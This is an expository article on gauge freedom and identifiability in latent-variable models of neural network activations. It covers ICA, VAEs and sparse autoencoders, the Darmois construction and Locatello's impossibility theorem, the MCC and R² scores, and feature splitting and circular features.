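# Gauge freedom in latent-variable models of neural activations, and the assumptions that fix the coordinates

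## What it means to recover a latent coordinate from activations

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains observed data through quantities not measured directly, called latent variables. Psychologists use such models to explain test scores by underlying abilities. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute, use them to explain activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network layer produces for one input. The researchers hope that each latent variable will match something a person can name, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the tense of its verb. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar goal for interpretability, which is to recover separate representations of concepts from a network's activations.

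Usually, many different sets of latent coordinates fit the same activations equally well, so a researcher who interprets one set may be describing an arbitrary result of the fitting procedure. Statisticians studied this problem, which they call identifiability, long before anyone applied it to neural networks, and most of the terms below come from their work.

### Two factors and a cloud of activations

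Suppose that a layer has only two units, and that two properties of the input determine its activation: sentiment, z₁, and formality, z₂. Across inputs the two vary independently, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The units respond as follows:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂  
x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

The decoder is the function that maps latent variables to activations, here a pair of weighted sums. The prior is the distribution the researcher assumes for the latent variables before seeing any data. Over thousands of inputs, the activations form an elliptical cloud stretched along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The researcher has to infer z₁ and z₂ from this cloud.

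Now take two other quantities, u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. They too are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a different decoder turns them into exactly the same activations:

x₁ = (3u + v)/√2  
x₂ = (3u − v)/√2

Raising u makes the sentence more positive and more formal, while raising v makes it more positive and less formal. Under the same prior, a model with axes u and v fits every point of the cloud as well as one with axes z₁ and z₂, but a researcher would name the two pairs differently.

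Independent component analysis (ICA), one of three families of model that recur in the literature, treats the data as a linear mixture of statistically independent sources and searches for the mixing matrix. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows that independence determines the sources, apart from their order, scale, sign and offset, if they are not Gaussian (normally distributed). Gaussian sources, like those in the example, can be rotated in any way without changing the data.

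A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the mixing matrix with a neural network, the decoder. A second network, the encoder, learns to estimate which latent values probably produced a given data point. The prior typically stays fixed while the decoder trains.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a large learned dictionary. The coefficients are called the code. In the simplest version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which drives many of them to zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and report that they had been used on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

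### Charts, reparameterisations and gauge freedom

A chart is an assignment of coordinates to the latent space, or to a region of it. The pairs (z₁, z₂) and (u, v) are two charts of the same space. A reparameterisation is an invertible change (smooth unless stated otherwise) from one chart to another, together with the change of decoder that undoes it. If g is the old decoder and h is the change of coordinates, the new latent variables are h(z) and the new decoder applies the inverse of h and then g, so the predicted activations stay the same.

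A reparameterisation that preserves a model's predictions is not always permissible, because the researcher has usually fixed more than the predictions. The gauge freedom of a model is the set of reparameterisations that leave everything the model is fitted to unchanged. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that a reparameterisation belongs to this set only if the model still allows the changed decoder and the change maps an allowed prior to an allowed prior.

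Their comparison of ICA with factor analysis, an older linear model with a Gaussian prior, illustrates both tests. The two models have the same form, but factor analysis fixes the scale of the latent coordinates and leaves their rotation free, while ICA does the reverse. Factor analysis uses a single prior, the standard normal distribution, which rescaling changes but rotation does not. ICA allows any prior with independent non-Gaussian components. Rescaling one component gives another such prior, whereas a general rotation destroys the independence. The remaining freedom therefore depends on the researcher's choice of model as much as on the data.

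In physics, a "gauge" is a choice of description that no measurement can detect. For example, adding ten volts to the potential at every point of a circuit changes no current. Latent-variable models involve the same kind of choice, and only quantities that don't depend on it can be recovered. *A Differentiable Covariance Calculus for Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which a hidden variable H with standard deviation σ produces two observed variables, aH and bH. Doubling σ and halving both a and b leaves the data unchanged, so the data determine the products aσ and bσ but not a, b and σ separately.

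Gauge freedom in latent-variable models also differs from gauge freedom in physics. Physicists don't look for a true gauge, but interpretability researchers often suspect that one coordinate system is special because its axes are the factors that produced the data. Further assumptions or new kinds of data can reduce the freedom in a latent-variable model, whereas no experiment can determine where zero volts lies. The term also covers discrete changes of coordinates here, as well as continuous ones. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, distinguishes a continuous gauge (rotation) from a discrete one (the order and signs of the axes) and finds that different kinds of information fix each.

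The freedom described so far is in the model that a researcher fits to the activations, and it leaves the activations themselves unchanged. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) formalises a separate freedom in the network. One can transform the output of a layer and cancel the transformation at the input of the next, which changes the activations but not the function that the network computes.

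### Identifiable up to a class

Few models determine their latent variables completely, so theorems in this area state how much ambiguity remains. A model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two versions that fit equally well differ only by a transformation in that class. The residual ambiguity is the set of reparameterisations still allowed after the researcher adds an assumption. The five classes that matter most are listed below, from widest to narrowest, for a latent space of d dimensions.

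| Class | What may still change | Free real numbers | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth invertible map | Any smooth bending or stretching | Infinitely many | The number of dimensions, and which regions hang together |
| Affine map (linear if there is no shift) | Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | d² + d | Straight lines and parallels |
| Rigid motion | Rotation, reflection and shift | d(d + 1)/2 | Distances and angles |
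| Element-wise rescaling with reordering | The unit, sign and order of the axes | d | Each axis, without its unit |
| Signed reordering | The sign and order of the axes | None | Each axis, with its unit |

Standard conventions account for some of the steps. Setting the mean of the latent variables to zero removes the shift. Requiring them also to be uncorrelated, with unit variance, reduces a linear ambiguity to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) notes that any orthogonal matrix preserves this normalisation, so reducing the ambiguity further, to signed reordering, requires a substantive assumption such as independence. Signed reordering is seldom a problem, because it leaves only 2ᵈ × d! alternatives (eight when d is 2), all with the same axes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) remark in *Statistical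 and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that there is no reasonable way to choose among them, since an object's horizontal position can just as well be measured from right to left.

The table ranks the classes, but they do not all nest. Stretching one axis is an element-wise rescaling but not a rigid motion, while a 45-degree rotation is a rigid motion but not an element-wise rescaling. The distinction between these two classes is the important one for someone who wants to name axes, because a model identifiable up to rigid motion preserves distances but leaves the axes arbitrary. If a model is identifiable up to rescaling and reordering, its axes are meaningful, though their units are arbitrary.

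Nonlinear models often recover the latent coordinates up to a reordering and a smooth invertible function applied to each coordinate separately. Each recovered coordinate still corresponds to one true coordinate, though its scale may be distorted. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses "disentangled" to mean recovery up to these changes.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the source

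Two training runs may give the same latent variables without recovering the factors that generated the data, so Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties. A method is statistically identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two runs that reach the minimum of the loss give the same latent variables, up to a transformation in that class. It is structurally identifiable up to the class if every such run gives the factors that generated the data, again up to a transformation in the class. Both definitions allow an approximate match, within a tolerance ε.

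Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. Suppose that transformations h₁ and h₂ in the class map the first and second runs' latent variables, respectively, to the true factors. Then applying h₂ followed by the inverse of h₁ to the second run's latent variables gives the first run's, so the two runs also differ by a transformation in the class. If retraining gives axes that differ by more than the class allows, at least one of the runs has failed to recover the true factors. The instability of SAE features across random seeds, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's failure modes, can therefore be a sign of this failure.

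The converse does not hold, because runs can agree without recovering sentiment and formality. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which the data vary most as its first axis and the direction at right angles to it as its second. In the example, the activations have variance 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it, so with enough data PCA finds the same two directions on every run. After rescaling to unit variance, its coordinates are u and v, up to sign, and each is a mixture of sentiment and formality.

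Researchers can test agreement between runs without knowing the true factors. Nelson and colleagues compared the representations of two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and expressed the average mismatch as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. The mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid motion (with an overall change of scale) and 0.131 after the best linear map. This order is expected, because a wider class of maps always fits at least as well. But most of the improvement over reordering comes from allowing rotation, which suggests that the copies share much of their geometry but orient their axes differently.

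Structural identifiability requires more, including a list of the factors. Researchers choose this list when they create synthetic data, but for other data more than one list may be right. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* with an electrical resistor. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage all affect the measurements, but two physical laws relate them, so only two can vary freely. A model that finds only temperature and current therefore has the same information as one that finds all four. Xi and Bloem-Reddy add that referring to true factors assumes that the latent variables are objectively real and that the model contains the true generating process. They suggest the more modest question of whether the task at hand gives the same answer under every transformation that the assumptions do not rule out.

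### Two scores: linear R² and MCC

When the factors are known, one of the two scores researchers usually report is linear R². They fit a linear regression that predicts the true factors from the recovered latent variables, and report the share of the factors' variance that the prediction explains. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) presents this as a test of linear identifiability, with 1 as perfect recovery. The regression can undo any invertible matrix and any shift applied to the factors, so the score tests recovery only up to an affine map. As Joshi and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish an affine mixture of the factors from a reordering of them.

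The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures recovery axis by axis. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) describes a version that computes the absolute correlation between every true factor and every recovered latent variable, finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total, and averages the matched correlations. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, a score of 1 corresponds to recovery up to rescaling and reordering. A rank correlation also allows a monotone transformation of each axis. Either score can measure agreement between training runs if the latent variables of a second run replace the true factors.

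In the example, linear R² is 1 for u and v because z₁ and z₂ are exact linear combinations of them. Their MCC is 0.71 because u and v each have an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each true factor. The raw activations x₁ and x₂, treated as recovered latent variables, also have an R² of 1, and their MCC is 0.89 even though each mixes both factors. A fairly high MCC is therefore not enough to justify naming the axes.

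Correlated factors make this worse. If sentiment and formality had a correlation of 0.9, the MCC of the raw activations would rise to 0.99 with no change in the mixing. Joshi and colleagues prove that, in general, the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the factors become more correlated. They also found that MCC stayed at 1 when a representation dropped most of the factors and kept the rest intact, because it scores only matched pairs. Noise can also score high when there are few samples. With as many latent variables as factors and only two samples per latent variable, random numbers scored 0.83. They consider MCC unreliable once the number of latent variables exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A study of 4,096-dimensional activations with a few hundred labelled inputs is far beyond that limit. Linear R² was much less affected by correlation and noise, but it tests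 the weaker property.

The gap between the two properties also appears in real networks. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained several kinds of SAE on two language models' activations for those sentences. Simple classifiers could predict nearly all the concepts from the SAE codes, and most features responded to a single concept. But each concept was typically spread over many features, and a classifier's performance generally kept improving until it had about ten of them. They conclude that the SAEs identified the concepts up to a linear map but not up to sign and order.

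## Why the activations alone cannot choose the coordinates

Many different sets of latent coordinates can explain the same distribution of a layer's activations, so collecting more activations does not remove gauge freedom, even with unlimited inputs. The argument for this has only a few premises and also shows which reparameterisations remain.

### From equal fits to a change of coordinates

Suppose two researchers fit models to the same layer. The first model has decoder g and prior P, the second has decoder g′ and prior P′, and both reproduce the distribution of the activations exactly.

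The first premise is that both decoders are injective, meaning that two different latent values never give the same activation. The second is that both decoders can produce the same set of activations. One can then take a latent value z from the first model, decode it, and find the single latent value that gives the same activation in the second model. This defines a map between the two latent spaces:

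h(z) = g′⁻¹(g(z))

The last premise is that if the models add noise to the decoder's output, they add the same kind, and the noise never turns two different distributions into the same one. Gaussian noise of a fixed size meets this condition, so we can leave noise out of the argument.

When z follows P, g(z) follows the distribution of the activations. Because the second model also fits, g′⁻¹ carries that distribution to P′, so h carries P to P′. The class of decoders must also contain the second decoder, g′ = g∘h⁻¹. We then say that the class can absorb h. These are the two tests that separated ICA from factor analysis. Any map that passes both gives a second model with the same fit, so the gauge freedom is the set of maps that carry an allowed prior to an allowed prior and that the decoder class can absorb.

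Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved this equality under the premises above. They also proved that h is the only map connecting the two models, except on a set of latent values with probability zero.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the result to random decoders. Its intersection theorem states that if every map in the intersection belongs to a group of transformations G, such as the reorderings and rescalings, the model is identifiable up to G. The theorem requires all allowed priors to cover the whole latent space and to agree on which sets have probability zero. It also requires every decoder to be a continuous injective map followed by a random step that is the same for all decoders and never turns two different distributions into the same one.

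Their example shows why the random step matters. A feature is off half the time. In one model, concept a occurs with probability 3/4 and turns the feature off with probability 2/3, while concept b occurs with probability 1/4 and always turns it on. In another model, two equally likely concepts determine the feature exactly. Both models fit, but no relabelling of concepts turns one into the other. Unrestricted randomness in the decoder therefore adds ambiguity that a change of coordinates cannot describe.

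Injectivity is also a real restriction for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has more atoms than the layer has units, so many codes give the same activation unless something limits how many atoms can be active at once. Without that limit, the freedom is larger than the intersection.

With linear decoders and a standard normal prior, as in factor analysis, the only maps that preserve the prior and that the decoder can absorb are rotations and reflections. A sufficiently flexible neural network can absorb any smooth invertible map, so every such map that preserves the prior remains. Further information rules out some of these maps. The training objective may restrict the decoder, and an anchor excludes every map that moves it. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with an observed auxiliary variable, a single map must carry every latent distribution in a family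 to its counterpart.

### A rotation and a twist

In the earlier example, sentiment z₁ and formality z₂ are independent and standard normal. Their joint density is exp(−r²/2)/(2π), where r² = z₁² + z₂², so it depends only on the distance r from the origin. A rotation about the origin changes neither r nor any area, so it preserves the prior.

The second transformation turns each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance r, sending (r, θ) to (r, θ + πr²/8) in polar coordinates. The matrix of derivatives has ones on its diagonal and one other non-zero entry, πr/4, so its determinant is 1. Since r is also unchanged, the map preserves both area and the standard normal density, which depends only on r. The new coordinates are therefore still independent and exactly standard normal. The map is smooth, and turning each point back by the same angle undoes it.

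The table compares this twist with a rotation by π/8 (22.5 degrees), which moves the point (1, 0) to the same place.

| | Rotation by π/8 | Twist by (π/8)r² |
|---|---|---|
| Image of (1, 0) | (0.92, 0.38) | (0.92, 0.38) |
| Image of (2, 0) | (1.85, 0.77) | (0, 2) |
| Image of (3, 0) | (2.77, 1.15) | (−2.77, −1.15) |
| Linear R² between old and new coordinates | 1 | 0.38 |
| MCC between old and new coordinates | 0.92 | 0.60 |

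The rotation keeps the sentiment axis straight, but the twist bends it into a spiral. A linear decoder can compensate only for the rotation, while a flexible decoder can compensate for both. Two flexible models can therefore fit the activations perfectly and still have a linear R² of only 0.38 between their latent coordinates.

This matters to anyone who tests an axis by moving along it, which usually means inferring the latent value of an activation, adding a fixed amount to one coordinate and decoding the result. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that two equally good models agree on the outcome for every starting point, axis and amount only if the map between them is a pure shift. Suppose an input has sentiment 1 and formality 0, and a researcher adds 1 to the first latent coordinate. In the original chart, the result has sentiment 2 and formality 0. In the rotated chart, it has sentiment 1.92 and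 formality −0.38, which is roughly what the researcher intended. In the twisted chart, it has sentiment 0.50 and formality −1.90, so the same change makes the input much less formal and slightly less positive.

The choice of π/8 is arbitrary, since any smooth function of r² can set the angle and give another model with the same fit. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) makes the general point that if a map preserves the distribution of a solution's latent variables, applying it to those variables gives another solution, so there are infinitely many solutions.

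### Any continuous prior with independent coordinates

A non-Gaussian prior does not remove the rotational ambiguity for a flexible decoder, although non-Gaussian sources do remove it in linear ICA. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to carry the rotation over to any smooth prior with independent coordinates.

The method uses the cumulative distribution function of each coordinate, which gives the probability of a value at or below a given one. Applying this function to a coordinate makes it uniform between 0 and 1. Applying the inverse of the normal distribution's function, Φ⁻¹, then makes it standard normal. Once all coordinates are normal, one can rotate them and reverse the first two steps. If F stands for the coordinate-wise distribution functions of the prior and R for the rotation, the whole map is

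a(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(R Φ⁻¹(F(z))))

Each coordinate has its original distribution at the end, and the coordinates are still independent.

If two coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1 and R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the normal scale, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) back on the uniform scale. This curved version of the rotation maps the square onto itself and preserves its uniform distribution, which an ordinary 45-degree rotation would not do. The twist would work equally well in place of R. Non-Gaussianity helps in linear ICA because a linear decoder cannot compensate for the bending in the first and last steps.

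### Independent coordinates always exist

An older construction starts from the activations and needs no true model. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), the French statistician Georges Darmois described it in 1952. The construction replaces the first observed variable with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, the third with its cumulative probability given the first two, and so on. Each new variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the values of the earlier ones, so all of them are independent.

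The two-unit layer makes this concrete. The activation x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ has variance 5, and given x₁, the activation x₂ is normal with mean 0.8x₁ and variance 1.8. The construction gives

y₁ = Φ(x₁/√5)  
y₂ = Φ((x₂ − 0.8x₁)/√1.8)

The first latent variable is the first unit on a new scale. The second is an increasing function of 2z₂ − z₁, which is formality with half the sentiment subtracted. The two variables are independent, and each mixes sentiment and formality. Starting with x₂ instead gives a different pair, in which one variable is the second unit on a new scale.

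*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, since independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as an independent component. One can also replace x₁ with another function of both activations before applying the construction, which makes that function a component. In a layer with more units than latent variables, one can apply the construction to a fitted model's latent coordinates instead.

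Gresele and colleagues add that the construction gives independent variables even when the true sources are dependent. Finding independent latent variables in a layer is therefore no evidence that the network represents independent properties. For the same reason, Gresele and colleagues conclude that a prior that stays the same for every input cannot fix the coordinates by itself, whether or not it makes them independent.

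Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, brought these ideas into modern ICA. They proved that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function is unrestricted, and they showed how to construct families of them. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) credits them with both general ways to construct a false solution, the Darmois construction and the smooth maps that, like the twist, preserve a distribution while mixing its coordinates. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also found that in two dimensions, under some further conditions, only a rotation remains undetermined if the mixing function must preserve angles locally. Combining such a function with the twist would violate this requirement, because the twist shears small shapes.

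### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Researchers working on VAEs ran into the same problem two decades later. Many groups had added penalties to the VAE loss, hoping each latent variable would match one factor of the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no such method can work for arbitrary data.

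Their theorem applies to any prior over two or more latent variables whose density is the product of one density per variable. For any such prior, infinitely many invertible maps from the latent space to itself preserve the distribution and make every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. The twist is one such map for the Gaussian prior.

Suppose a method recovers z perfectly, with one coordinate per factor. A second model has latent variables h(z), where h is one of these maps, and produces exactly the same data. The method receives only the data, so it returns the same representation whichever model generated them. If the second model did, every coordinate of that representation depends on every factor. No method can recover the factors of both models, however much data it has.

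Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this will not surprise readers who know the ICA literature. They regard their explicit construction as new. It produces latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other, even for priors, such as the uniform, that a rotation does not preserve. Their proof covers only priors with independent coordinates, although they expect a similar result for others.

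### Does training choose the coordinates anyway?

The obvious objection is that real data, such as images and sentences, have structure, and that architectures, optimisers and penalties favour some solutions over others. These preferences, called inductive biases, might lead training to the right axes even though other axes fit equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts much of this, acknowledging that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data and that some model may naturally converge to the true latent variables.

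The objection is correct, but it implies that something other than the activations determines the coordinates. A bias that favours one chart is an additional assumption, even if it is unstated. Locatello and colleagues argue that the bias must then be strong enough to single out a set of solutions, and that the data must be such that those solutions are the true ones.

Gresele and colleagues propose that each source should influence the observations in its own direction, meaning that the columns of the decoder's matrix of derivatives are orthogonal. They give evidence that this condition excludes many false solutions, including common ones from the Darmois construction. However, the two-unit layer violates it, because sentiment acts in the direction (2, 1) and formality in the direction (1, 2). Among linear decoders with a standard normal prior, the condition instead selects the axes u and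 v, the same mixtures that PCA finds. Orthogonality is more plausible in a layer with thousands of units, where two random directions would be nearly orthogonal, but it is still an assumption about the network.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a condition that removes the freedom completely when there are as many latent variables as observed ones. The prior must be fixed, and the first observed variable must depend only on the first latent variable, the second only on the first two, and so on. Each observed variable must also increase with its own latent variable. Every training run that fits perfectly then gives the same coordinates. In the example, these are the Darmois coordinates on a normal scale, with the first unit as the first axis. Two reasonable-looking assumptions give different unique answers here, and neither answer is sentiment and formality.

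Locatello and colleagues tested whether the usual biases are strong enough by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors. They used six VAE variants, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, all with the same architecture. The penalties generally made the sampled latent variables less correlated but did not reliably separate the factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

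They could not pick out the good runs without labels either, because reconstruction error and other label-free scores were not consistently related to disentanglement. They also tried reusing the method and penalty strength that had scored best in an earlier run. With a new seed but the same data and the same measure of disentanglement, this choice did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% with different data, and to 54.9% when both the data and the measure were different.

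These were small VAEs trained on simple images, so the figures do not carry over to an SAE trained on a language model's activations. But they are evidence against relying on training to find the right axes, because the penalties were designed to find them and the results still depended heavily on the seed.

More recent work tries to state the helpful bias explicitly. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) assume nothing about the distribution of the latent variables except that they are free to vary, and restrict how they act on the observations. In the strictest version, no two factors affect the same observed variable. If the learned decoder has the same property and no factor splits into smaller independent parts, the factors are identifiable up to their order and an invertible change within each one. Weaker versions allow some overlap. An image of separate objects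 comes close to the strict condition, since each object covers its own pixels. The units of a neural network usually don't meet it because, as Squires and Ravikumar note, a single unit typically responds to a combination of several features.

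## Four things that can happen to an axis: rotation, rescaling, splitting and vanishing

When no assumption picks out the right coordinates, the fitted axes can differ from the factors behind the activations in four ways. Axes can rotate, so that each mixes several factors, or they can change scale. A factor can also split over several coordinates, or vanish from all of them. Rotation and rescaling are always changes of coordinates, and splitting and vanishing can be too, but those two also happen when the number of latent variables in the fitted model doesn't match the number of factors, or when the model leaves some of its latent variables unused.

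### Rotation

A rotation replaces the latent vector z with Rz, where the matrix R preserves all distances and angles and does not reflect. In two dimensions, rotating the axes by an angle α gives

u = z₁ cos α + z₂ sin α  
v = −z₁ sin α + z₂ cos α

Let z₁ and z₂ again be sentiment and formality, independent and standard normal. After a rotation of 30 degrees, u = 0.87z₁ + 0.5z₂, so sentiment accounts for 75% of its variance and formality for 25%. Inputs with u = 2 average 1.73 on sentiment and 1 on formality. A researcher who labels the axis by reading its highest-scoring inputs will see positive, rather formal sentences. They may call it "sentiment" and overlook the formality, or invent a concept such as "professional praise" to cover both. Steering along u also changes both factors, as it did after the earlier 22.5-degree rotation. At 10 degrees, formality would account for only 3% of the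 variance, so a small rotation may do little harm.

If the remaining freedom includes every invertible linear map, an axis can have the right label and still steer badly, because the effect of moving along it depends on which other coordinates are held fixed. Suppose z₁ is sentiment and z₂ is formality, and the model uses the coordinates s = z₁ and t = z₁ + z₂. Then s is exactly sentiment, and any test of its label would confirm that. But formality equals t − s, so raising s by 1 while holding t fixed also lowers formality by 1.

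### Rescaling

Rescaling replaces a coordinate zⱼ with h(zⱼ), where h is a smooth function that always increases or always decreases. In the simplest case, h multiplies zⱼ by a constant, and dividing the decoder's weights on zⱼ by the same constant leaves its output unchanged, as in the earlier example of one hidden variable behind two observed ones. *Bayesian neural networks and dimensionality reduction* (Sen, Papamarkou and Dunson, 2020) removes this freedom from a neural-network decoder by requiring the first-layer weights on each latent coordinate to form a vector of length 1.

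Sparse autoencoders need the same constraint on their atoms. Without it, lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients would make the usual penalty on coefficient size arbitrarily small (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). A standard normal prior also fixes the scale, but its unit is one standard deviation across the inputs the researcher happened to collect.

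Multiplying an axis by a positive constant preserves ratios such as "twice as much" along that axis, but not comparisons between axes. Suppose input B differs from input A by 3 units of sentiment, and input C differs from A by 4 units of formality. B is closer to A, but doubling the sentiment values changes the distances to 6 and 4, which makes C closer. Shifting the zero point changes ratios even along a single axis. For example, 20 °C is numerically twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

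A monotone warp preserves only the order of values along an axis. Under h(z) = z + z³, sentiments of 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 10 and 30, so the second value goes from twice the first to five times the first. Adding 1 to the new coordinate raises the original sentiment by 0.68 from a starting value of 0, by 0.21 from 1 and by 0.07 from 2. The label "sentiment" is still correct, and a suitable threshold still selects the same inputs. But a researcher can't say that an intervention doubled the sentiment, or expect equal steps to have equal effects.

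### What a change of coordinates cannot do

A smooth invertible map loses no information, because its inverse recovers every old coordinate from the new ones. It also preserves the number of dimensions, because the derivative matrices of the map and its inverse multiply to the identity in either order, which is possible only if both are square. Gauge freedom therefore cannot delete a factor from the latent space or add a latent variable to it.

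In the strict sense, a factor splits when more than one coordinate depends on it, and vanishes when no coordinate is a function of it alone. Sentiment has split here because both s and t depend on it. Formality has vanished as an axis, although t − s recovers it.

The effect is more severe with more dimensions. Suppose a linear model has 16 independent standard normal factors, one of which is sentiment, and an orthogonal map turns them into 16 coordinates, each a sum of all the factors with weights of +1/4 or −1/4. Each coordinate then has a correlation of 0.25 with sentiment in absolute value, and explains 6.25% of its variance. A researcher who looks for a single coordinate with a correlation above 0.5 will conclude that the network does not represent sentiment, even though a linear regression on all 16 coordinates would recover it exactly.

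### Feature splitting and the search for canonical units

In a looser sense, a feature splits when a larger SAE uses several atoms for inputs that a smaller one covered with a single atom. Leask and colleagues cite an atom that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, separate atoms responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one atom for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They detect such cases by checking whether a classifier trained on k atoms clearly improves with one more. They consider such splitting fairly harmless, since both atoms are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful.

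The codes of the two dictionaries have different numbers of coefficients, so no invertible smooth map relates them. Dictionaries of different sizes also differ in how well they fit the activations. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the smallest (768 atoms) to 1.14 in the largest (98,304 atoms). Splitting across dictionary sizes is therefore not gauge freedom, but it leaves the researcher with a similar choice between descriptions.

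Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). To test completeness, they inserted atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed information. One such atom responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart among the 768 atoms of the smallest SAE. Other atoms increased the error because they duplicated existing ones.

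Larger dictionaries were not atomic either. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six atoms are enough, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary of nine atoms, one for each combination, needs only one active atom per input. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and all atoms have length 1, the total size of the coefficients falls from 2 to 1.41 with no loss of accuracy, so the sparsity penalty favours the compound atoms.

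Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the atoms of a 49,152-atom dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each atom of the first dictionary. An atom for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original atom out of five candidates in 73% of cases, against 20% by chance. But the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so many of them may not be simple compounds.

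Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete set of atomic features, and advise researchers to choose the size for the task. The evidence for this comes from two small language models, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to give different dictionaries and codes even at a fixed size.

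### Days of the week and the limits of one chart

Some factors cannot have a single axis even in a perfect model. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days.

No continuous coordinate can give every point of a circle a different number. It would have a smallest and a largest value, and two separate arcs connect the points with those values. The coordinate would take every intermediate value on both arcs, so two different points would share a number. Cutting the circle avoids this but makes the coordinate jump at the cut. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, these neighbouring days are 6 apart, and their average is 3, which is Thursday.

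One remedy is to use several overlapping charts, each with a single coordinate for part of the circle. Another is to use two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. With Monday at angle 0, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the two days can't be distinguished by cosine alone. Steering along one coordinate also fails, because adding 1 to Tuesday's cosine gives a point halfway in angle between Monday and Tuesday but 1.8 times as far from the centre as any day. Because the days lie on a circle, one factor has to be split over two coordinates, and rotating the pair only changes which day is at angle 0.

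SAEs can split the circle much further. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 atoms trained on points from a circle. Each atom was active on one arc, and the SAEs with more atoms had slightly lower loss. With four atoms at right angles, a point midway between two of them needs two coefficients of 0.71, but with eight evenly spaced atoms it needs one coefficient of 1.

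Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this arrangement tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as the circle.) Alternatively, a few atoms can span the plane containing the circle and be active together on every input from it. They found that trained SAEs mix the two arrangements, dividing some parts of a manifold finely and covering others redundantly. This complicates steering, because raising one atom pushes the activation off the curve, and labelling, because the atoms make sense only as a group.

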